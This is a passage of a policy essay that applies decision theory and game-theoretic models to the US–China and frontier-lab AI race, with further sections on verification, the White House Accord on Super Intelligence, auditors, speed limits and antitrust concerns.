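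Suppose that the country has no influence on its rival, but that the rival may reason so similarly that it is certain to make the same choice. If it doesn't, it is as likely to pause as to race. With the scores above, EDT favours pausing only if the chance that the rival reasons this similarly is above 20 percent.

That is a strong assumption about the United States and China. They have different political systems and different intelligence about each other, and their leaders answer to different people. Much of what they share, such as published research, is visible to both and so drops out in the way just described.

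Governments that reason alike may also choose differently because they are in different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states with the same values and the same view of the danger, but one may be ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and both think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. With the paper's main settings, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. They would make these opposite choices even if each could predict the other perfectly.

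Correlated choice is more plausible between frontier labs, which have much more in common than rival states do. A 20 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will settle a question by nearly identical reasoning is much easier to accept than the same figure for Washington and Beijing. For states, correlation is more likely to matter as a supplement to influence. Suppose the rival is otherwise equally likely to pause or race, and a pause would raise its chance of pausing by 15 percentage points through influence. Another 5 points from correlation would then be enough to make pausing and racing equally good under EDT.

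### What secrecy and timing do to influence

A rival can't respond to a pause it doesn't know about. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by researchers at the policy institute RAND, has a basic model in which two countries choose once, at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, so neither can influence the other.

Suppose instead that the rival has a 70 percent chance of pausing if it knows the country has paused, 30 percent if it knows the country has raced, and 50 percent if it doesn't know. The causal gap is then 40 points multiplied by the chance that the rival finds out in time. CDT favours pausing only if that chance is above one half, so a country that pauses should want its rival to be able to verify the pause.

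In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are optimistic that countries could check whether a rival is building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. They expect an ASI project to need enormous data centres that other countries could easily observe, though they accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power.

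Katzke and Futerman also discuss a problem that has blocked many arms treaties. Inspections thorough enough to show that a country is complying may also expose its military secrets. They think the problem is mild for ASI, because an ASI project would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. This was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from the same general abilities that customers pay for, and a rival can't tell from a satellite picture whether a data centre is serving customers or training the next model.

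A pause can't influence a rival that has already committed itself. But if the countries choose repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating. Abraham and colleagues point out that the threat of punishment fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. With no known last round, sufficiently patient countries can keep cooperating, but AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game.

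The scores above leave some room for cooperation. Suppose both countries are pausing and each would go back to racing for good if it caught the other cheating. Staying paused is worth 80. A country that secretly starts to race gets 85 if it builds AGI before the rival responds and 50 if it doesn't. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if its chance of building AGI in time is above about 86 percent. Abraham and colleagues also count the returns on ordinary AI along the way, which can help or hurt cooperation depending on whether caution or speed earns more. In either case, the threat of a return to racing deters cheating most while AGI is some way off. The threat weakens as AI speeds up AI research and a cheater can hope to finish before anyone notices.

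In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear what kind of incident would lead either side to use it. After a summit in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The US had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). None of this lets either country verify a pause, but a working channel would let one announce a pause and explain what it expected in return.

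### Choices that undermine themselves

A country that races because it thinks its rival is slow may prompt the rival to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that this could make racing a self-fulfilling prophecy. They argued in mid-2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. Their claim is harder to defend now that, as Berkowitz notes, President Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China.

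Suppose that racing is worth 80 against a slow rival and 0 against a fast one, because two fast countries would both neglect safety. Pausing is worth 60 either way. A country that is 80 percent sure its rival is slow gives racing a score of 64, so it races. If racing would itself cut the chance of a slow rival to 50 percent, the correct score was 40, and the country should have paused under both CDT and EDT. Its mistake was to use 80 percent instead of 50 percent when it scored racing.

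The two theories recommend different choices if racing doesn't affect the rival but is evidence of what the rival is doing. Suppose that both governments decide in secret and tend to find the same arguments persuasive. The country should then put the chance that its rival is slow at only 50 percent if it decides to race, and at 90 percent if it decides to pause. Before deciding, it puts the chance at 80 percent, so CDT favours racing, by 64 to 60. Once it decides to race, however, its estimate drops to 50 percent, the score for racing falls to 40, and it wishes it had paused. If it switches to pausing, its estimate rises to 90 percent, the score for racing rises to 72, and it wants to switch back.

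Jeffrey proposed testing choices like these for ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. An act is ratifiable if someone who has decided on it still expects its effects to be at least as good as those of the alternatives. In this example, neither racing nor pausing is ratifiable, so the country can't use the test to choose between them.

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan used cases with this structure to argue against CDT. In the best-known case, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, and he is fairly sure he isn't one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT he should press it, since pressing can't turn him into a psychopath. Most people think this is terrible advice. Under EDT he shouldn't press it, because pressing would be strong evidence that he is about to die. Not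 pressing isn't ratifiable either, since once Paul decides not to press, he becomes surer that pressing would be safe.

Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, reply that nobody should act on first impressions. The country should treat its own leanings as evidence about its rival and keep adjusting them until they settle. In the racing example, they settle when the country is 37.5 percent likely to race. It then thinks there is a 75 percent chance that its rival is slow, and both acts score 60. CDT now permits either act, which is better than requiring the country to race. But EDT still ranks pausing above racing, by 60 to 40, and it is hard to see why a country should be content with an act that it expects to regret as soon as it chooses it.

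With the original scores, racing is always ratifiable because it dominates. If racing alone is worth 75 instead of 85, the best act depends on what the rival does, and pausing is better if the rival is more than two thirds likely to pause. Two countries that reason alike could then both race or both pause, and be glad of their decision either way. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Much of the literature on national racing is about whether the real scores are closer to the version with 85 or the one with 75.

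### Is racing alone better than pausing together?

The fact that countries are racing to build AI doesn't prove that racing benefits them, though people often treat it as proof. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the situation to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. That other cities are doing this is not a good enough reason for a city to want the biggest horse in its own square. A city may also be mistaken about its interests and might stop if someone showed it what was inside the horse, so its rivals should not assume that nothing will change its mind.

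Katzke and Futerman accept the main premise of the case for racing, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing disastrous. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres, unless it didn't understand what ASI could do, didn't know about the project, or expected to win. But a rival that didn't understand ASI wouldn't be racing, Katzke and Futerman think the project is unlikely to stay secret, and a race the rival expected to win would be too close to leave anyone time for safety. If the rival could steal the results instead of attacking, the lead would disappear. Even a country that avoided these dangers could lose control of an AI stronger than any army, or see the few people who controlled the AI overthrow its democracy.

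In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. (The printed table seems to have the 2 and the 0 swapped, but their description makes the intended order clear.) A country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11 percent, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than racing alone, so a reader who doubts that racing alone would go so badly will also doubt the conclusion.

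Abraham and colleagues leave the size of the danger open. Racing dominates in their one-shot model if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Let A be the value of building AGI first, B the value of coming second, and x a cautious country's chance of beating a racing one. Let c be the expected harm to both countries if either races. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. Winning is worth 80 points more than coming second, so the expected gain from racing is 16 points, before subtracting c. If c is more than 16, mutual caution is stable.

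But c is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country whose rival is already racing has nothing to lose by joining in. This is the marginal-risk argument again. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a cautious country can reduce the danger even when its rival races, because it might win. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. Racing also makes a country more likely to win. The model's central quantity is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. For two evenly matched countries, the model's formulas give these thresholds.

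| Setting | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, and the winner is harder to predict | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser gets 30% of what the winner gets | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Anyone who thinks losing control of ASI could mean extinction will probably consider it well over 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That makes a moratorium possible but not easy. In the first setting, if catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, a country should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure its rival will. That threshold falls to 20 percent if catastrophe is five times as bad.

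In this model, a country that "pauses" can still win, and whatever it then builds is perfectly safe, so pausing here is closer to very careful development. If a careful winner instead had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the first threshold would rise only from 1.6 to about 2.0.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see the cost as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Most of this evidence is from Western countries, and it doesn't show what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the paper's authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. None of this affects the paper's mathematics, but the claim that a moratorium is getting closer needs better support.

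Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely most heavily on influence. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma and lower two of the scores, one because racing is dangerous and the other because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. This leaves:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer dominant because it is no better than restraint against a rival that holds back. But it is never worse, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race if it took the rival's choice as given. The case for restraint depends on their claim that a rival is much less likely to race if the country holds back. With the 70 and 30 percent figures, holding back scores 2.1 and racing 1.6. They ask readers to consider only the order of the scores, and leave out the possibility that extinction would be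 much worse than domination by a rival. Including it could push the score for mutual racing below 0, which would make restraint the safer choice even against a rival that raced.

An essay in Lawfare reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument. When two countries are level in the race, each has to think seriously about losing, so both find calling it off more attractive than a country with a comfortable lead would.

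### The strongest case for racing

A careful advocate of racing can take the rival's reaction into account. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* uses "race thesis" for the view that an American effort to build dominant AI is the country's best bet even if it provokes rivals to obstruct the effort or launch their own. In the example, the advocate thinks a is only slightly larger than b. China has its own reasons to want powerful AI, and might treat an American pause as a chance to catch up.

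The best-known statement of this case is a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that a treaty on AI safety "seems fanciful to me" (quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*). If he is right, the country can only race or be left behind, and it cannot get the 80 points for pausing together.

Being left behind might also deserve a score much lower than 40. Aschenbrenner thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. If the country scores pausing alone at 0, racing wins by 60.5 to 56 even when a is 0.7 and b is 0.3. At those probabilities, racing wins whenever pausing alone scores less than 15. A country that fears domination this much needs a more responsive rival, or better proof that the rival has paused, before pausing becomes the better choice.

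Racing may also reduce safety less than its critics suppose. Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need the strongest models applies to countries too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that such models may soon help do the research. A country with a secure lead can also give up some of it to be more careful. These points strengthen the case for racing against a rival that is well behind. They do little to support racing against an equal, because neither side has a lead to give up.

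The advocate's most persuasive argument concerns bargaining. If the United States promised to pause no matter what China did, China could race alone for 85 points and would have no reason to pause too and get 80. China has a reason to pause only if it expects the US to resume racing in response to its own racing, leaving both with 50. That threat has to be believable, so the US would need to keep the chips, researchers and laboratories required to restart quickly. This argument supports keeping the ability to race while offering to pause, which a country can do without racing now.

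## The White House Accord: a rule that labs respond to

A government that cannot bind a rival country can still set rules for its own labs. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Despite its name, the accord covers the models these companies are building now. Gan describes its four layers:

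- internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

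The accord initially had no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have its board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. The technical controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

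### Why old behaviour is a poor guide to new rules

A government usually judges a proposed rule by forecasting its effects on labs as they behave now. But the rule may change how labs behave, and then the forecast is wrong for the same reason that an insurer would be wrong to use the fire rate among uninsured houses to predict fires in insured ones.

Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. In the usual example, unemployment had for years tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. But that pattern depended on people not expecting the policy. Once they expect higher inflation, workers ask for higher wages and firms have no reason to hire more of them.

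Something similar could happen with AI tests. Suppose labs tested 40 models last year and found dangerous hacking skills in eight. The government decides that any model with such a finding must wait six months, and expects to delay about eight models a year. But because a finding now delays a release, labs test less thoroughly and report only four. The other four dangerous models are released on time, and nobody knows they are dangerous. The task force faces this problem with incidents, which it told labs to report in October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If reports fall next year, models may be behaving better, or labs may be looking less hard.

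People may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. A driver who feels safer in a seat belt may drive faster. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that new car-safety rules in the United States had saved no lives overall because drivers had responded by taking more risks. Later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect, and seat belts do save lives, so it matters how large the response is.

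Past data can mislead a government even if nobody responds to its rules. Years with strict rules may contain more incidents than years with lax ones only because governments tighten rules after alarming incidents, just as governments in the nuclear example armed when they sensed danger. A government that already knows about the incidents can take them into account, so it would make the same choice under EDT and CDT.

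### More safety work, faster racing

Gan uses the model of three racing labs to estimate how much labs might respond to the accord. In the model, each lab can still choose its research share, so the accord does not slow the race, but the accord's audits could reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work.

To estimate the upper limit of this benefit, Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. This assumption favors the accord, which sets no minimum. If the labs kept their research share at 50 percent, Gan's equations imply that the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But the labs raise their research share to 75 percent, and the faster race cancels about a quarter of the gain, leaving the risk at 53.6 percent.

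The labs speed up because extra safety work reduces the danger that another month of delay would prevent, while the prize for winning stays the same. They stop at putting 75 percent of their computing power into research only because they have none left. The other quarter goes to safety, and none goes to serving customers. Real labs need customers' money, so they would probably speed up less.

Audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive, for example by showing labs which of their methods fail. Labs in the model respond by racing faster, as they do with shared safety methods.

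| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their original speed | Risk after labs speed up | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as high | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times as high | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 44% | 29% |

So better safety research still helps, but by a quarter to a third less than a government would predict from labs' current speed.

The model cannot predict how well the audits will work. An auditor might stop a lab from using an AI model that would have escaped its control, or might miss the problem because the lab chose what to show. Auditors could also slow the race if boards waited for their reports before approving the next AI model. Because each company hires its own auditor, two labs could still have figures that nobody can compare, the same problem that caused the repeated relaxation under OpenAI's rule.

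### Rules that act on speed

A speed limit shared by all labs has a much larger effect in Gan's model. The limit that would be best for the labs as a group lowers the risk to about 6 percent, or to 4.1 percent if labs also use 25 percent of their computing power for safety.

That limit would make the takeoff period last almost six years, so Gan also calculates the best limit that delays the end of the period by no more than 12 months.

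| Rule for three labs | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% of computing power goes to safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Speed limit with at most a 12-month delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed limit the labs would choose together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A delay of one year therefore reduces the risk more than a fivefold increase in safety spending does. This holds only if safety researchers use the extra months well. If they learned nothing in that time, the delay would increase the risk.

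Members of Congress have proposed rules of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

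In Gan's model, AI systems make research ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. If the narrower ban kept productivity at its starting level and labs still used a 50 percent research share, Gan's equations give a takeoff period of about 30 months, roughly the same as with the one-year speed limit. Labs would probably respond by putting more computing power into research, so the real delay would be shorter. The government would also have to distinguish an AI system that builds better AI from one that helps an engineer write code, which is hard when AI already does much of the coding.

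### What hidden progress does to an agreement

A limit on speed works only if someone notices when a lab breaks it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that, unlike Gan's labs, can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. In their model, the danger begins only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety work.

If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, a firm gains by slowing to the pace of safety progress for a while, even if its rival never slows, so the two cannot both keep racing forever. At intermediate levels of danger, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. They will race if both expect a race, but if both expect restraint, they can hold back indefinitely because cheating would restart the race.

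In that middle range, a government might get both firms to slow down without forcing them, by convincing each that the other will. The accord could help because its signatories plan to meet regularly, but so far they have agreed to discuss safety standards, not speed.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain. If a rival cannot see a firm's new models until the firm deploys them, the firm can cheat and build a lead before the rival notices. It keeps that lead even if the rival then starts to race immediately. The incentive to cheat grows with the delay before the rival notices.

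The table shows the longest lag at which two firms can keep to a safe pace. It uses the growth and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations and assumes, for simplicity, that the danger is constant once AI gets ahead of safety. The units of time are abstract, so only the pattern matters.

| Danger per unit of time | Longest lag that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None: the firms race even if nothing is hidden |
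| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

When the danger is moderate, an agreement works only if rivals learn about each other's progress almost immediately. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working within the labs could make this possible. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

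The accord's auditors could do the same job, but as Gan points out, the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. An auditor who reports only to a lab's own board does not shorten the lag for the lab's rivals. Requiring auditors to tell the other signatories how capable each lab's unreleased models are would be a small change to the accord and, on this analysis, a valuable one. However, labs would also learn exactly how far ahead their competitors were, and a lab that was only just behind might hurry.

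### Slowing down together and competition law

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

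Existing law leaves some room for cooperation. Under US Justice Department guidance that Gan cites, officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting bodies by their overall effects on competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan thinks this approach supports separating rules on pace and safety from agreements on prices or output, but says it does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. The distinction is also blurry, because a customer waiting for a better AI model might see an agreement to delay it as a restriction on output. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

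The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). That may make the labs less worried about government enforcement, but their customers can still sue. Even a failed lawsuit could make executives afraid to discuss a slowdown with each other. If the labs are in the middle range, where each lab's restraint depends on what it expects from the others, that fear could help keep them racing.

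A speed limit set by Congress would largely avoid the problem, because labs would be obeying a law and not making a deal.

### The case against speed limits

Critics quoted in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Gan's model gives this some support. If every lab must slow down equally, their order stays the same, so a lab that is behind has little chance to catch up. A limit on only the most advanced models would let smaller labs catch up, though the leaders might then face more rivals when the limit ended.

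Delay also makes sick people wait longer for treatments that better AI might have found. Gan's calculation leaves out this harm, and all the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs, because it counts only what the labs stand to gain or lose. How these harms balance depends largely on how dangerous full speed is. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the labs' preferred limit avoids 69 percentage points of risk for a delay of 51 months. If the risk is 25 percent, the best limit avoids 21 points for a delay of about 30 months. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan find median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Under those estimates, no limit can avoid more than 10 points, and someone who accepts them could reasonably decide that this reduction doesn't justify years of delay.

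A limit may also make a later race faster. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so after a year the labs would have four times as much, enough to double the pace of research. If a new government then lifted the limit, the labs would have another year's safety knowledge, but less time to react to each new model.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. Neither an inspector outside a data centre nor a rival country can easily measure a research share. A limit on capabilities needs tests that labs cannot game. Even a well-enforced American law would not bind Chinese labs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but says this is difficult beyond a state's borders. Each lab would also gain by secretly breaking the limit, as it would by breaking a promise to go slowly.

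These objections are stronger against a limit that lasts for years than against a short one with inspectors inside the labs. A one-year delay burdens patients less and gives foreign rivals less time to catch up, but in Gan's main case a 47 percent risk remains.

### What labs do before a rule begins

A government should compare the world with the rule to the world without it, and the two start to differ when labs first expect the rule. A fixed-probability assessment starts too late, because it assumes that labs' position on the day the rule takes effect doesn't depend on whether they expected it.

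The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait shows why this matters. In Gan's model, 18 months is the whole takeoff period at racing speed, so a limit that Congress passed at its start would begin just as it ended. Suppose, to keep the example simple, that a one-year speed limit cuts the risk to 47 percent if it begins before the takeoff period does, and has no direct effect otherwise. If there is an even chance that it begins in time, the expected risk is:

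0.5 × 47 + 0.5 × 75 = 61 percent

The law seems to cut the risk by 14 points. But labs that see a limit coming might try to get as far as possible before it starts. If they raise their research share to the 95 percent maximum, Gan's figures put the risk at 81 percent when the limit comes too late, and the expected risk rises to 64 percent. The rush could also bring the takeoff period forward. If that lowers the chance that the limit begins in time from 50 to 30 percent, the expected risk becomes:

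0.3 × 47 + 0.7 × 81 = 70.8 percent

Only about four of the 14 points are left. If the law had less than about an 18 percent chance of being in time, passing it would be worse than doing nothing. Congress could avoid most of this by imposing a temporary limit immediately and using the 18 months to write a better one. EDT and CDT agree here because the law causes the rush.

Labs may also prepare for a rule in useful ways. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. A company that expects this has a reason to build good controls now, while it can still influence the standards.

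The accord may itself be partly a response to rules that do not exist yet. A company that fears a speed limit might sign a voluntary agreement in the hope that Congress will see less need for one. Suppose that the accord's audits lower the risk from 75 to 70 percent if there is no speed limit, but reduce the chance that Congress passes a timely one from 30 to 15 percent. With the limit, the risk is 47 percent in either case. The expected risk is then:

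Without the accord: 0.3 × 47 + 0.7 × 75 = 66.6 percent

With the accord: 0.15 × 47 + 0.85 × 70 ≈ 66.6 percent

In this example, the accord achieves nothing even though the audits work. But it could make a law more likely by showing that audits are practical and giving Congress a text to start from. Lawmakers began to require safety frameworks in a similar way, after labs had written their own. If the accord raised the chance of a speed limit to 40 percent, the expected risk would fall to 60.8 percent, so the accord's effect on Congress would matter more than what the auditors find.
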